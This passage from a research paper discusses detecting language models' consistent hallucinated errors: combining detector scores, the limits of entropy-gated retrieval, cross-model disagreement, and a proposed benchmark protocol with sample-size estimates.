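Suppose two detectors each have an AUROC of 0.79 and make independent mistakes. Adding their scores gives an AUROC of 0.87 and raises recall at a 3% false-alarm rate from 23% to 39%. Marking an answer as an error when either detector flags it raises recall to only about 28%, because each detector's false-alarm rate must be held to about 1.5% to keep the total at 3%. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, adding them raises recall to only 29%.

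Tan and colleagues' results suggest that real scores catch many of the same errors. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, converting AUROC to recall gives 29% for a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself and 27% for a probe on Llama-3.2-3B. If the two scores were independent, they would reach about 48% together, but the fused score reaches only 33%, which implies a correlation of around 0.6. With Llama-3.1-70B as the verifier, its probe alone reaches 40% and the fused score 41%.

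An external check can also miss confident errors if it runs only when the model is uncertain. The system in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) retrieves documents only when the entropy of the model's prediction is high. Its errors have higher entropy than its correct answers on average, but common misconceptions often have low entropy, so the system often skips retrieval for errors that need it. Its developers conclude that it needs an additional verifier. Hamidieh and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing every answer with other models' answers, even when the first model answers consistently.

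When one model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, another model's answers often vary. Of the 347 questions that LLaDA and Dream both got wrong, there were 181 where LLaDA always gave the same wrong answer and Dream's answers varied, and 17 where the reverse was true.

Retrieval can have a similar effect on a single model. When Ganesh and colleagues added it, many persistent errors began to vary with the wording of the prompt, because different wordings retrieved different documents. Checking whether answers agree across several wordings, each with its own search, might catch errors that neither search nor an agreement check catches alone. Nobody seems to have tested this on repeated errors, or combined a probe with search to detect them.

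### A benchmark for missed errors

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, offer a starting point. They run sixteen detectors on the same model answers from seventeen datasets, with the same labels, and record how long each detector takes. They found that a detector's ranking depends on the task and the model, and that access to activations raises the best possible score without guaranteeing a better one. But their main measure is AUROC over all errors together, not recall on the repeated ones. A benchmark for missed errors could build on their code as follows:

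1. Draw twenty answers to each open question. Use ten for the agreement check and keep the other ten for detectors that need samples, so that no sample both selects an error and scores it.
2. Set the agreement threshold on separate questions so that it flags 3% of correct answers. The errors that pass form the test set, and the correct answers that pass are the comparison.
3. Label each error by whether some rewording corrects it, whether it depends on a strong association with the subject, and whether the top search results repeat it.
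4. Run every detector on the same answers, and set its threshold on separate questions so that it flags a further 3% of the correct answers that passed. Repeat at 10%.
5. Report recall for each label, along with the time each detector takes and the recall of summed scores from pairs of detectors.

The benchmark would have to be large. Measuring a recall of 23% to within five points takes about 270 errors. With 200 correct answers, a threshold at 3% false alarms depends on only six of them, so a couple of thousand correct answers would be safer. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong and 12% of its errors repeat in every sample, as on SQuAD, collecting 270 of these repeated errors takes about 7,500 questions. Collecting 270 errors of a type that makes up a tenth of the repeated errors would take about 75,000.
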